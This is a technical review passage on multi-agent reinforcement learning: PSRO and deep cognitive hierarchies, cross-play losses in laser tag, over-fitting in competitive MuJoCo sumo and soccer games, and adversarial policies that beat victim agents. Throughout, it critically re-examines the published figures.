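Independent learners face only the opponent that is learning alongside them. Iterated best response trains against the latest finished opponent, and in the penalty game it would alternate between left and right forever. Fictitious play gives equal weight to everything the opponent has done so far, and in two-player zero-sum games the average of its policies approaches an equilibrium. It can be slow because it can increase a policy's share only by training that policy again. Double oracle, the method in the penalty example, sets the shares directly from the table, but in the worst case, such as rock-paper-scissors, it has to add every policy in the game.

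### Why every policy keeps a minimum probability

Lanctot and colleagues did not want to train against an exact equilibrium of the table. Games with more than two players, or games that are not zero-sum (like laser tag), may have many equilibria, and the new policies would over-fit to one of them. Even in a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium mixture may give some policies no weight. The learner then never meets the situations those policies lead to, and may play badly if an unfamiliar opponent leads it there.

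They therefore gave every policy a probability of at least γ/(K+1), where γ is a number between 0 and 1 and K+1 counts the trained policies plus the random one. With ten trained policies and γ = 0.4, each keeps at least 3.6%. One of their three ways to compute the mixture, projected replicator dynamics, builds this floor in. If x is one player's mixture, y the other's and A the first player's payoff table, the probability of policy k changes at the rate

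dx_k/dt = x_k[(Ay)_k − xᵀAy].

The bracket is the policy's average score minus the average score of the whole mixture, so policies that score above average gain weight. After each small step, the program replaces any mixture that has a probability below the floor with the nearest mixture that meets it. Without the floor, a policy whose probability reached zero would stay at zero, because its probability changes at a rate proportional to x_k.

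A later variant, introduced in *Policy Abstraction and Nash Refinement in Tree-Exploiting PSRO* (Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman, 2025), handles unvisited situations differently. It generates new policies from a subgame perfect equilibrium, which requires sensible play even in parts of the game the players are not expected to reach. The method converged faster this way than with an ordinary Nash equilibrium.

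### The parallel version

PSRO trains its policies one after another, and each new policy may have to relearn basic skills. For laser tag, Lanctot and colleagues used a parallel approximation of PSRO called deep cognitive hierarchies (DCH). It fixes the number of levels in advance and trains them all at once, with one process for each player at each level. Level 0 is the random policy, and each higher level trains against a mixture that includes the policies below it.

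The processes periodically save their policies to a shared disk and load each other's latest versions, which may be slightly out of date. Each process updates its mixture from the scores of the games it samples, rather than from a payoff table. This is another reason for the minimum probability, because a policy that never plays produces no data. Avoiding the table matters most with many players, since a table for n players with K policies each has Kⁿ cells.

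### What happened to the laser-tag losses

The cross-play test was the same as for the independent learners, except that each agent was now a ten-level mixture.

| Game and map | Trained together (D̄) | Trained apart (Ō) | Printed loss | Printed loss, independent learners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser tag, small2 | 28.20 | 26.63 | 5.5% | 34.2% |
| Laser tag, small3 | 27.00 | 23.45 | 8.2% | 62.5% |
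| Laser tag, small4 | 18.72 | 15.90 | 15.0% | 71.7% |
| Gathering, field | 139.70 | 138.74 | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Pathfind, merge | 90.15 | 91.49 | below 0 | 2.2% |

The 8.2% loss printed in the small3 row again doesn't match the row's means, which give a loss of (27.00 − 23.45)/27.00 = 13.1%. For the printed loss to be right, the mixed pairs would have to average about 24.8 points.

Lanctot and colleagues also list a "JPC reduction" of 28.7% on small2, 54.3% on small3 and 56.7% on small4. These are differences in percentage points, such as 34.2 − 5.5 = 28.7. Recomputing both small3 losses from the means changes that map's figure to 47.6. They wrote that the reduction grows with the size of the map, which is true in percentage points. However, DCH removed a similar share of the original loss on each map (about 84% on small2, 78% on small3 and 79% on small4). The reduction in percentage points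 grew because the larger maps had more loss to remove.

The mixed pairs improved on all three maps, from 20.03 to 26.63 on small2, from 9.06 to 23.45 on small3 and from 5.71 to 15.90 on small4. Co-trained pairs' scores rose by 17% on small3 but fell by about 7% on small2 and small4, which also reduced the proportional loss on those two maps. On small4, the gap between the two kinds of pair narrowed by 11.6 points, with 10.2 coming from better mixed pairs and 1.4 from worse co-trained ones.

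In the control games, where there was almost no loss to remove, DCH lowered the scores of mixed pairs by about 6% in gathering and 14% in pathfind, possibly because the mixture still includes weak early policies and a random one. Such policies would be especially harmful in pathfind, because neither player is rewarded until both arrive.

Lanctot and colleagues repeated the test with only the highest-level policy from each run. The losses were 14.7% on small2, 27% on small3 and 11.8% on small4. They concluded that the mixture was important because losses were larger without it, but on small4 the top policy alone lost less than the mixture's 15.0%. So playing the mixture seems to help on the two smaller maps but not on the largest. Training against a mixture still accounts for much of the benefit, since a single policy trained this way lost far less than an independent learner on every map.

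On small4 they also varied the number of levels. The loss was 24.6% with three levels, 15.6% with five and 15.0% with ten, so nearly all of the improvement came by level 5. (They print the reduction for three levels as 44%, but 71.7 − 24.6 is 47.1.) Differences of a few points between some of these results may be noise, because the independent learners' loss on this map depended heavily on which runs were included.

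The reason the mixed pairs improved is less clear. An agent that trains against opponents with different habits has to learn to search for them in more than one place and to hit targets that move in different ways. Either skill would raise the total score, so the results don't show whether the original problem was that agents expected to meet in different places or that their fighting skills were too narrow.

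The DCH runs may also have become more alike. Every run starts from the same random level-0 policy, so the level-1 policies in all runs learn to play against the same opponent, and the later levels build on them. Independent learners have no such common starting point. If this similarity closed the gap, DCH agents would do well with each other but might still do badly against an agent trained differently. The published laser-tag table pairs DCH agents only with other DCH agents. Playing them against the independent learners from the first experiment would have been an easy way to check.

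### Broad competence and equilibrium in Leduc poker

Lanctot and colleagues did use outside opponents in Leduc poker, a zero-sum card game. The six-card deck has a jack, queen and king in each of two suits. Each player puts in one chip and gets a private card. After a round of betting, one card is dealt face up, and a second round of betting follows. A player whose card matches the face-up card wins, and otherwise the higher card wins. The game is small enough for a computer to find exact best responses and use them to calculate NashConv.

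They compared PSRO and DCH with neural fictitious self-play (NFSP), an earlier version of fictitious play for neural networks. In NFSP, one network learns a best response and another learns to imitate the average of past best responses. The fixed opponents were a random player and two bots based on counterfactual regret minimization, a standard method for solving poker games. One bot played the average strategy after 500 rounds of that method, which had a NashConv of only 0.064, and the other always took that strategy's most likely action.

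PSRO and DCH had lower NashConv than NFSP early in training but levelled off, and NFSP ended up closer to equilibrium. PSRO and DCH did better against the fixed bots. The penalty game has a similar trade-off. Against a keeper who dives left 70% of the time, a kicker who always shoots right scores 69%, while an equilibrium kicker scores its usual 55%. But a keeper who knows that the first kicker always shoots right can hold that kicker to 20%. Lanctot and colleagues suggest that PSRO and DCH policies learn to recognise and exploit an opponent's flaws during a game, with some loss of precision. They also think NFSP had an advantage late in a hand because it learns an average action for each situation, whereas PSRO and DCH mix only over whole policies.

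The best γ also depended on the goal. In DCH, 0.4 gave the lowest NashConv, but 0.1 was best for winning against the bots.

Later experiments were less favourable to both PSRO and NFSP. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, argue that Leduc is a poor benchmark for neural networks because it rewards precise play in a few recurring situations. They computed exact exploitability, which is half of NashConv, in five much larger games, including versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex in which players can't see each other's moves. Over 7,000 training runs, PSRO was mostly uncompetitive and NFSP usually did worse than ordinary policy-gradient methods, which directly adjust the probabilities of actions. These methods trained in plain self-play, with a larger bonus for random actions than is usual in single-agent problems. Forkel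 and colleagues had also found that a larger bonus of this kind almost closed the cross-play gap in Hanabi.

Rudolph and colleagues tested only the original form of PSRO, for ten million steps, and caution that later variants or longer training might do better. Still, their results suggest that an agent in a two-player zero-sum game may not need a stored set of opponents to become hard to exploit.

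### Cost and team games

DCH trades reliability for speed. In *Pipeline PSRO*, McAleer, Fox and colleagues (2020) point out that users must guess the number of levels before training starts and provide a process for each one. The lower levels also keep changing after they have stopped improving, which disturbs every level above them. In their tests, DCH never reached low exploitability in Leduc. Their own parallel version of PSRO freezes the lowest unfinished level once it stops improving, while the levels above get a head start by training against policies that are still changing. It reached an exploitability of 0.4 almost twice as fast as a simpler parallel version.

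Another drawback of PSRO is that it normally trains each player's best response on separate games. In *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response*, Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek (2026) instead recorded one set of games between the current mixtures and used it to train all the players. In Leduc, the simplest version stalled at a higher NashConv than ordinary PSRO. The recorded games covered only situations that the current mixtures reach, and a best response may need to reach others.

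The best version took half of its actions during recording from the best responses under training. It came close to PSRO's NashConv with half as many training episodes, which is the expected saving when two players share one budget. Bighashdel and colleagues also prove a limit on the error that such changes to the recorded play can cause, but at this setting the limit is as large as the whole range of payoffs, so the evidence that the method works is experimental. In three simulated games of chasing and pushing, both this version and ordinary PSRO had lower estimated NashConv than independent learners. But Bighashdel and colleagues acknowledge that even with this saving, the method needs substantially more experience than typical multi-agent training.

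Finding best responses is harder still in team games, where each one is a whole team's strategy. Xu, Liang and colleagues (2023) illustrate the difficulty in *Fictitious Cross-Play* with a team version of rock-paper-scissors. Each team has two players, who each choose 0 or 1. Two 0s make rock, two 1s make scissors and one of each makes paper. (Their statement of the rules swaps paper and scissors, but their analysis requires this version.) If both teams play scissors, a player who switches alone turns the team's move into paper, which loses. Both players would have to switch together to make rock and win, so self-play got stuck on scissors.

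PSRO can escape by training a team's best response jointly against a frozen opponent. However, each new team has to start from scratch, because a team that starts from an earlier policy tends to get stuck in the same place. Fictitious cross-play reduces this cost by training one main policy continuously, alongside a series of counter-policies that learn to beat its past versions. The main policy plays itself 20% of the time and otherwise plays its past versions and the counter-policies. (The "cross-play" in the name is therefore part of training, not a test between separate runs.)

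Xu and colleagues compared the methods in a three-against-three battle on a grid, giving each the same amount of training. They estimated exploitability by training new teams to beat the teams each method produced. Fictitious cross-play scored 10.6, compared with 22.5 and 24.6 for two versions of PSRO and 28.7 for self-play (lower is better). The PSRO teams attacked aggressively but usually over-fitted to one way of attacking, even though they had trained against a mixture of opponents. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the huge number of possible strategies, of which PSRO's sets contained very few.

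## Competitive MuJoCo: over-fitting to one opponent

Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues built four one-against-one combat games in MuJoCo, a program that simulates the physics of jointed bodies, for *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (2017; presented at ICLR 2018). They reported that policies trained for very long over-fitted to their own opponents and did not generalise to others, such as opponents from a run with a different random seed. They published no scores for this, so the evidence has to come from two related experiments on the choice of training opponents, whose results have other possible explanations.

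### The four games

Each player is either an ant, with four legs and eight powered joints, or a humanoid, with two legs and 17 powered joints. The humanoid has to learn to stand before it can do anything else.

| Game | How to win | Reward at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal | The players start face to face, and each tries to reach the far side first | Winner +1000, loser −1000; both −1000 if neither arrives |
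| You Shall Not Pass | A runner tries to reach the far side and a blocker tries to stop it | Runner +1000 or −1000; blocker −1000 if the runner gets through, +1000 if it stops the runner and is standing at the end, 0 if it stops the runner but is not standing |
| Sumo | Knock the opponent down or push it out of a round ring | Winner +1000, loser −1000; both −1000 for a draw |
| Kick and Defend | A kicker tries to get a ball past a keeper and through a goal | Successful player +1000, the other −1000; a successful keeper gets 500 more for touching the ball and 500 more for still standing |

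None of these games is exactly zero-sum. In Run to Goal and Sumo, a player gets +1000 for a win and −1000 for a draw or a defeat. Both players' scores can therefore fall in cross-play if agents that trained separately draw more often than agents that trained together. In Sumo, the game used in both main experiments, training therefore aims to raise the win rate, and an agent has no reason to turn a likely defeat into a draw.

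### How the agents trained

Bansal and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how far each update can move the policy. In each iteration, the program collects 409,600 time steps of play and estimates an advantage A for every action, which is how much better the game went after that action than the agent's own forecast. It then adjusts the network to increase the average of

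min( l·A, clip(l, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A ),

where l is the action's new probability divided by its old one, and clip holds l between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, the program gains nothing by making a good action more than 20% likelier than before, or a bad one more than 20% less likely. The next iteration starts from fresh games.

A reward that comes only at the end of a game is of little use to a beginner. A humanoid that moves at random will almost never kick a ball past a keeper, so it has no success to learn from. Bansal and colleagues therefore began with an exploration reward at every step, for things like standing up and moving towards the goal, and faded it out. The reward at step t was

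r_t = α_t·s_t + (1 − α_t)·R (the second term only at the last step),

where s_t is the exploration reward and R is the reward for the result. The weight α fell steadily to zero over the first 500 iterations, or 1,000 in Kick and Defend, which was typically 10–15% of training.

Agents that kept the exploration reward throughout training lost clearly to agents that did not. In Sumo they learned only to stand and move towards the middle of the ring, and in Kick and Defend the kicker carried the ball towards the goal, but a properly trained keeper stopped it easily. So the fighting skills came mainly from competition. The choice of opponents matters because for most of training an agent learns only from the results of its games against them.

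The simplest choice of training opponent is the other agent's latest version. When Bansal and colleagues tried this with ants in Run to Goal, one agent pulled ahead early and the other never recovered. They got better results by drawing a random older version of the opponent for each game, and made this their standard method. In the symmetric games an agent could train against its own past versions, while in You Shall Not Pass and Kick and Defend each role had its own policy.

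### The reported failure against other seeds

Even with these precautions, Bansal and colleagues saw policies over-fit to their opponents when training went on for very long. Another symptom they mention is that win rates oscillated during training as the agents adapted to each other. OpenAI's post about the work, *Competitive Self Play*, describes the problem in stronger terms, calling the policies "precisely tailored to counter specific opponents" and adding that they would fail against new opponents with different characteristics.

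Neither account gives a win rate against agents from other seeds or the number of runs compared, and neither includes a cross-play matrix like those Lanctot and colleagues published for laser tag the same year. Readers can't tell whether the agents lost a few more games against these opponents or nearly all of them, or whether ants and humanoids were equally affected.

The oscillations are weaker evidence of a cross-play drop than a failed match against an independently trained opponent would be. They resemble the cycles in the penalty game, but they come from games within a single run, and such cycles don't necessarily lower the average score against independently trained opponents.

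The claim that opponents from other seeds would be unfamiliar has better support. Bansal and colleagues observed that different seeds often led to somewhat different behaviour. In one Sumo run, humanoids learned a stable stance and used their heads to knock each other over. In another, one agent learned to charge while its opponent waited near the edge and stepped aside. Stepping aside works well against a charge, but it may achieve nothing against an opponent that holds its ground. A match between agents from those two runs would have tested the claim directly.

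A simpler kind of over-fitting also appeared in Kick and Defend. Kickers that always trained with the ball in the same place learned to kick it only from there. When the positions of the ball and players varied widely from the start of training, the kickers didn't learn to kick at all. The solution was to start with a little variation and increase it gradually. An opponent that always behaves the same way could narrow an agent's skill just as a fixed ball does, although an opponent that is also learning changes over time.

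Researchers still often test such agents only within a run. In *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control*, Rho, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained agents for ant sumo, humanoid boxing and two other games by having them play their latest saved version in 60–80% of games and earlier versions in the rest. In each of three independent runs, they tested the final policy against versions saved throughout that run. It won or drew more than half of its games against every version, which they took as a sign that it had not over-fitted to a particular opponent.

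That result is good evidence that the agents had not forgotten how to beat their past selves, but those opponents all came from the agent's own training run. Four people each played five games against the ant and won two of the twenty, which is a small test against outsiders. Three runs had already been trained, so playing their final policies against each other would have needed no further training.

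### How far back to draw opponents

Bansal and colleagues' first experiment compared ranges of past opponents. If v is the number of the latest version, the program picks an opponent at random from versions δv to v. With δ = 1 the agent meets only the latest version, with δ = 0.5 versions from the most recent half of training, and with δ = 0 versions from the whole history. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls this δ-uniform self-play and equates δ = 0 with fictitious play.

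For each body, they trained four Sumo agents with different values of δ and matched them against each other. They compared agents with equal training time at 30 points, spaced 100 iterations apart after the first 3,000 iterations. They played 800 games for each estimate. The table gives each agent's average results against the other three. The remaining games were draws.

| Training opponents | Humanoid wins | Humanoid losses | Ant wins | Ant losses |
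|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest version only (δ = 1) | 25% | 53% | 34% | 41% |
| Most recent fifth (δ = 0.8) | 40% | 40% | 36% | 42% |
| Most recent half (δ = 0.5) | 63% | 17% | 36% | 41% |
| Whole history (δ = 0) | 35% | 54% | 50% | 32% |

Bansal and colleagues concluded that training against the latest opponent gave the worst performance. The difference in win rates was large for humanoids. The latest-only agent won 13% of its games against the agent trained on the most recent half of the opponent's history, and lost 59%. Among ants, only the agent trained on the whole history was clearly better than the others. The latest-only ant was two points behind the next two and nearly even with them head to head, winning 37% and losing 36% against one, and winning 35% and losing 36% against the other.

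These averages are a less precise test of the method than the number of games suggests, because there seems to have been only one training run for each setting. Chance variation over 800 games is under two percentage points, and averaging over 30 checkpoints reduces it further, but all 30 versions of an agent come from the same run. A lucky seed could easily move an agent's average by a few percentage points, and perhaps by much more.

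Ants did best when their opponents were drawn from the whole training history, while humanoids did much better with only the most recent half. Bansal and colleagues suggest that an ant moving at random is still a useful opponent in a small ring, but a humanoid moving at random falls over within a few steps, so an agent learns nothing from playing it. This probably explains part of the difference. However, versions from the first 500 iterations, when the exploration reward was still fading, make up only a sixth of the history at iteration 3,000 and a twelfth at iteration 6,000. Unless humanoids stayed weak long after that, games against these early versions seem too few to explain a drop in the win rate from 63% to 35%, although they would have been a larger share earlier in training.

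The experiment also can't separate over-fitting from lack of skill. Every match was between agents from different runs, so there are no within-run results to compare with. The latest-only humanoid may have wrestled well only against the opponent it trained with, or it may have wrestled poorly in general. The results fit a simple ranking by strength. Among humanoids, the recent-half agent beat the other three, the recent-fifth agent beat the remaining two, and the whole-history agent beat the latest-only agent. If each agent had been fitted to a different style of opponent, one might have expected at least one cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, though four agents give few chances to see one.

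Later comparisons are mixed on whether older opponents help. In *RoboStriker* (2026), a study of simulated humanoid boxing, an agent trained against its opponent's whole history won 62.35% of bouts against one trained only against the latest version. The latest-only agent cycled severely during training and forgot earlier skills. These boxers had already learned human boxing moves and practised on a stationary target, so even their oldest opponents could stand and fight. This fits Bansal and colleagues' explanation of why old opponents were less useful to their humanoids.

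But Zhong, Zhou and Peng (2020), in *Efficient Competitive Self-Play Policy Optimization*, found no such benefit in a similar sumo game with ants. Agents trained against random past versions scored 49.3% against agents trained on the latest version (±1.3 points, four runs of each method). Both kinds of agent started as imitations of the same already trained wrestlers, which may have left little room for the methods to differ. In a small grid version of football, where agents learned from scratch, those trained on the latest version scored 61.8% against those trained on random past versions. Zhong and colleagues think training on random past versions is slow because agents spend much of their time on weak opponents.

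*Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026) reports a similar result for a card game. With both learning algorithms tested, agents that trained only against their current policy did better than agents that also trained against saved versions of themselves. In one comparison, the win rates were 64.8% and 61.6%, respectively. Training against old versions may keep an agent from cycling through the same strategies, but it also takes up games that the agent could have played against stronger opponents. Which effect is larger seems to depend on the game and on how weak the old versions are.

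Policies can still cycle when an agent trains against its older versions. *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework* found that policies cycled under various self-play methods in a simple test game. An agent's history contains only strategies that arose in its own training run, so drawing opponents from a longer window of past versions does not necessarily prepare it for an independently trained opponent.

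### A pool of three against policies trained alone

To counter over-fitting, Bansal and colleagues proposed training several policies at once and having them play each other. Before each game, the program randomly picks a policy from the pool as the opponent, using either its current version or an older one. They found that starting each policy from a different random seed was enough to make the policies differ. Like PSRO, this method exposes an agent to a mixture of opponents, but it doesn't calculate the mixture from a payoff table or add new policies one at a time.

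To test it, they trained three Sumo policies in a pool and three others alone by self-play. They took the policy with the highest average training reward over the last 500 iterations from each group and played the two against each other, again with 800 games for each estimate. The policy from the pool won clearly with humanoids, but the two methods performed about equally well with ants.

Bansal and colleagues suspect that ants gained little because their behaviour varies too little from run to run. If three ants all learn to wrestle in the same way, training one against the other two is much like training it against itself. In the window experiment, three of the four ants had nearly equal results, which fits this explanation. But the whole-history ant did clearly better than those three, which suggests that ants can benefit from varied opponents. Perhaps an ant's own past provides most of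 the variety that a pool would add.

They could have checked this by pairing the three solo ants with one another. Ants that wrestle in nearly the same way should split their wins about evenly and draw about as often as each one does against a copy of itself. Lopsided results would have counted against the explanation.

Zhong and colleagues also found that training in a group helped ants little. They trained several pairs of agents together and matched each agent with the most difficult opponent in the group instead of a random one. Ants from groups of eight pairs scored 51.0% against ants trained only on their own latest opponent. In grid football, agents from groups of six pairs scored 71.3% in the same comparison. The ants' shared starting point may again explain some of the difference.

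For the humanoids, the pool may have produced a stronger wrestler without reducing over-fitting. Bansal and colleagues note that a policy training alone sometimes gets stuck with poor behaviour, and that pools were less prone to this. A humanoid that never learned to keep its balance under pressure would lose to the pool's best policy, but it would also do badly against a good opponent from its own run. In that case the pool would have improved general skill, and the result would be weak evidence of how well the solo policies handled unfamiliar opponents.

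The way they chose the finalists may also have favoured the pool. A pool policy earns its training reward against the other policies as well as itself, so a high reward is a sign that it is the best of the three. A solo policy earns its reward only against its own versions, so a high reward could mean that it is strong or that its past versions were easy to beat. The solo policy that played in the final may therefore not have been the best wrestler of the three.

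Other experiments confirm that training in a larger group can make agents stronger, but not in every game. *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2021) compared group sizes in four games. In Capture the Flag, agents trained alone had an Elo rating of 751, compared with 936 for groups of two and 1042 for groups of four. (Elo measures playing strength, and a 291-point gap corresponds to winning about 84% of games.) Larger groups also did better in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, but group size made no difference in a harvesting game or a traffic game.

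These ratings come from matches between agents that trained separately, so we can't use them to distinguish over-fitting from lack of skill either. For Sumo, a measure of skill that doesn't involve an opponent would help to tell the two apart.

### Standing up in the wind

Bansal and colleagues ran one test without an opponent, though they didn't use it to compare pool and solo policies. They measured how long a humanoid trained in Sumo could stay upright in gusts of simulated wind. It had never experienced wind in training, and it received zeros in place of the usual information about an opponent. They compared it with a humanoid with the same kind of network that had trained alone to walk, also with PPO.

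The agents had 50 steps to steady themselves before the first gust. A new gust came every 50 steps and lost a tenth of its force at each step, so it had almost vanished before the next gust began. Episodes lasted at most 500 steps, and each figure below is an average over 200 episodes.

| Initial force of each gust | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 | 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sumo agent, steps before falling | 372 | 327 | 247 | 181 | 123 |
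| Walking agent, steps before falling | 179 | 139 | 116 | 103 | 95 |

The Sumo agent lasted about twice as long as the walker in the weaker winds, and its advantage shrank as the wind got stronger. Even in the strongest wind, the walker stayed up for an average of 45 steps after the first gust, so OpenAI exaggerated when it said the walking agents fell over immediately. The Sumo agent's results also varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 146 steps at the weakest force.

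Part of the sumo agent's advantage may come from comparing it with a walker. A walking body is probably easier to tip over than one that has learned to hold its ground, because it is already in motion. The walker had also never trained against pushes, which are a large part of sumo. A humanoid trained alone to stand still against random shoves would have been a stricter test of whether competition itself produced the better balance.

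Still, the Sumo agent clearly had some skill that did not depend on one opponent, because it kept its balance with no opponent present. It could still have over-fitted its tactics by learning attacks that work only against the opponent it knows. If the solo and pool humanoids had stayed upright equally well in the wind, poor balance would have been a less likely reason for the solo policy's defeat.

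## MuJoCo agents that beat unfamiliar opponents but lose to trained ones

Bansal and colleagues published the trained agents from their MuJoCo games, which let other researchers play agents from different seeds against each other. Gleave and colleagues did this in 2019, but they focused mainly on adversaries, new policies trained only to beat one frozen agent, the victim. In You Shall Not Pass, where a runner tries to get past a blocker, the released blocker won 47% of games, while the adversary won 86% without ever standing up.

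Gleave and colleagues concluded that agents can do well against ordinary opponents and still have serious weaknesses. Their adversaries are good evidence of the weaknesses, but the evidence that the agents do well against ordinary opponents is weaker. This is partly because Bansal and colleagues released only one pair of agents for You Shall Not Pass, so there are no released agents from different seeds to match against each other in that game.

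### Eleven victims and their opponents

The experiments covered every game except Run to Goal, which differs from You Shall Not Pass only in how a player wins.

| Game | Released agents | Pairings within a seed | Pairings between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kick and Defend | 3 kickers, 3 keepers | 3 | 6 |
| You Shall Not Pass | 1 runner, 1 blocker | 1 | 0 |
| Sumo, humanoids | 3 wrestlers | 3 | 3 |
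| Sumo, ants | 4 wrestlers | 4 | 6 |

In Sumo, a pairing within a seed matches an agent against a copy of itself. Each pairing played 1,000 games, so the standard error of a win rate is at most 1.6 percentage points. The small number of seeds limits the results more than this error does.

Each victim also faced an opponent that moved at random and one that applied no force to its joints. Gleave and colleagues trained five adversaries against each victim from different seeds and kept the best. They used PPO, the same algorithm that had trained the victims. An adversary could play its victim without limit but had no access to the victim's network. Training took 20 million time steps, compared with 680 to 1,360 million for the victims.

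The adversaries also had different incentives from the original agents. Gleave and colleagues rewarded an adversary only for winning, not for staying on its feet. In Sumo, they changed the rules so that a wrestler who fell without being touched lost instead of drawing.

### Results against ordinary opponents

The random and motionless opponents won less than 1% of games in Sumo and You Shall Not Pass, but as many as 30% to 50% in Kick and Defend. A keeper that applies no force does nothing to stop a shot, so the kickers often failed without real opposition. They lacked general skill, so a keeper's win rate partly reflects the kicker's own mistakes.

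The released opponents were harder to beat. In a talk about the work, Gleave and colleagues reported that the keeper won 80% of the time in an ordinary game of Kick and Defend, and that one humanoid wrestler won 71% of the time against another. The 80% figure appears to come from a keeper and kicker with the same seed, and the 71% figure from wrestler 3 playing wrestler 2, since the researchers chose these pairings for their videos. If so, the kicker won at most 20% of games against its own training partner, and wrestler 2 lost 71% of its games against an ordinary opponent from another seed.

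By these figures, at least one kicker and one wrestler were losing to some ordinary opponents. This fits poorly with Gleave and colleagues' argument that their victims win against a range of opponents and so, unlike the laser-tag agents, are not coupled to their training partners.

The inference would be doubtful even if the victims had won every match, because coupling is a difference between scores against familiar and unfamiliar opponents. A kicker that scored 90% of the time against its own keeper and 60% against others would beat every keeper and still have a drop of 30 percentage points. Unfamiliar opponents can also be easier to beat than a co-adapted partner, as they were for the kickers in the penalty example.

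Wins against random and motionless opponents are little evidence that a policy generalizes to other skilled opponents, since a policy closely fitted to one skilled opponent could also win those matches. Testing generalization requires comparing scores against opponents from the same training seed with scores against opponents from different seeds, separately for each role.

*Adversarial Agents in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, an informal replication published online, includes such a comparison. Its tables don't label the percentages, but they appear to be the victims' win rates. These are the figures for Kick and Defend, with pairs from the same seed in bold:

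| | Keeper 1 | Keeper 2 | Keeper 3 | Motionless keeper | Adversary trained against this kicker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kicker 1 | **58.1%** | 57.7% | 57.7% | 60.4% | 38.4% |
| Kicker 2 | 33.3% | **33.4%** | 35.4% | 41.4% | 33.0% |
| Kicker 3 | 38.8% | 37.6% | **39.0%** | 60.8% | 17.8% |

The kickers averaged 43.5% against keepers from their own seed and 43.4% against the others, so there was essentially no cross-play drop. They averaged 29.7% against their own adversaries. The opponent's seed hardly mattered in Sumo either. Humanoids won 20.0% of games against their own copies and 20.8% against agents from other seeds, while ants won 37.6% and 38.6%.

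However, the similarity between columns is suspicious. Three keepers trained separately should differ at least a little in skill, yet each kicker did almost equally well against all of them. The three adversaries also had nearly equal results against any given kicker, although each had trained against a different one. This pattern would appear if the program had mistakenly loaded the same opponent for several columns. The write-up has other inconsistencies. The text gives the first humanoid adversary a 70% win rate, but the table shows the victim winning 37.4% of the same games. The tables are at best weak evidence that the agents were not coupled.

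The claim also seems to conflict with Bansal and colleagues' report that some of their policies failed against opponents trained with other random seeds. But those policies had trained for a very long time, and the released agents may have come from runs that stopped earlier or turned out better.

### Where the adversaries succeeded

The adversaries' success varied greatly between games and victims.

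| Victim | Ordinary opponent's win rate | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Runner, You Shall Not Pass | 47% | 86% |
| Kicker, Kick and Defend | 80% | 93% |
| Second humanoid wrestler | 71% | 62% |

The largest gain was against the runner. Counting a win as 1 and a loss as 0, the adversary scored 0.39 more per game on average than the released blocker did, so the released pair's NashConv was at least 0.39. In Kick and Defend, the adversary's win rate was 13 percentage points higher than that of the released keeper, which already won most of its games.

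The gain in You Shall Not Pass depends on the scoring. Under the original rewards of ±1,000, a blocker that stopped the runner got nothing unless it was standing at the end. An adversary that stops the runner 86% of the time but is never standing at the end would average −140. The released blocker would average −60 if it was standing after every win, and would outscore the adversary as long as it was standing after more than about 83% of its wins. The adversary shows that the runner is easy to beat, but it may not show that the released blocker could have earned more under the original rewards.

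In humanoid Sumo, an adversary cannot lie down, because falling loses the game. It learned to kneel in a stable position in the middle of the ring. The first victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. Against the second and third victims, the adversaries won only 62% and 45% of games, less than the best released opponents.

The 62% result also shows that the adversary's training fell short. The adversary trained only to beat the second wrestler, yet the third wrestler beat it more often, at 71%, without ever having trained against it. A perfect best response would win at least 71% of the time, because it could copy the third wrestler's policy. Evaluations should therefore include ordinary opponents as well as trained adversaries.

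Adversaries did poorly against ants. Gleave and colleagues suggest that a victim is easier to attack when the opponent controls more of the victim's observations. A humanoid opponent's position fills 24 of the victim's input numbers, compared with 15 for an ant's. But the bodies also differ in balance, so the comparison can't isolate this effect. A two-legged humanoid may fall after a few bad steps, while the same mistakes might barely affect a four-legged ant.

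### How a blocker wins without blocking

To find out how the adversaries won, Gleave and colleagues hid the opponent from the victim. They replaced the opponent's position in the victim's input with a fixed value typical of the start of a game and left the rest of the policy unchanged. In You Shall Not Pass, this "masked" runner did much worse against the ordinary blocker but almost always beat the adversary:

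| | Runner's win rate against the released blocker | Runner's win rate against the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Normal runner | 53% | 14% |
| Masked runner | 22% | 99% |

The adversary won because the sight of its body led the normal runner to move badly and fall. It was not physically stopping the runner, since a masked runner, which couldn't see it, got past. The blocker that was harder for the normal runner was easier for the masked runner, so no single ranking by strength can describe these policies.

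The informal replication found the same reversal. Masking raised its runner's win rate against the adversary from 30.1% to 99.4%, but lowered it against the released blocker from 48.9% to 25.1%. Masking failed as a defence in its other games, where the masked agents usually lost to every opponent. The replication attributes this to its masking method, which held the opponent's relative position fixed even as the victim moved. Gleave and colleagues reported a similar trend in their other games, but the clearest evidence for this mechanism comes from a single runner.

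They also examined activity inside the victims' networks. At each time step they recorded the outputs of the network's internal units as a list h of 128 numbers. They then fitted a probability model to the lists recorded while the victim played a familiar opponent, which in Sumo was a copy of the victim. The model was a mixture of 20 bell-shaped clouds,

p(h) = w₁N₁(h) + w₂N₂(h) + … + w₂₀N₂₀(h),

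where each N is a normal distribution with its own centre and shape, and the weights w add up to 1. A high p(h) means that the activity resembles what the familiar opponent produced. To check the model, they kept back some recordings of games against that opponent, and they collected 20,000 time steps against each opponent.

Activity was least typical against the adversary and only slightly more typical against the random opponent. In Kick and Defend and ant Sumo, activity against opponents from other seeds was nearly as typical as in the held-back recordings. In humanoid Sumo, it was as atypical as against the random opponent.

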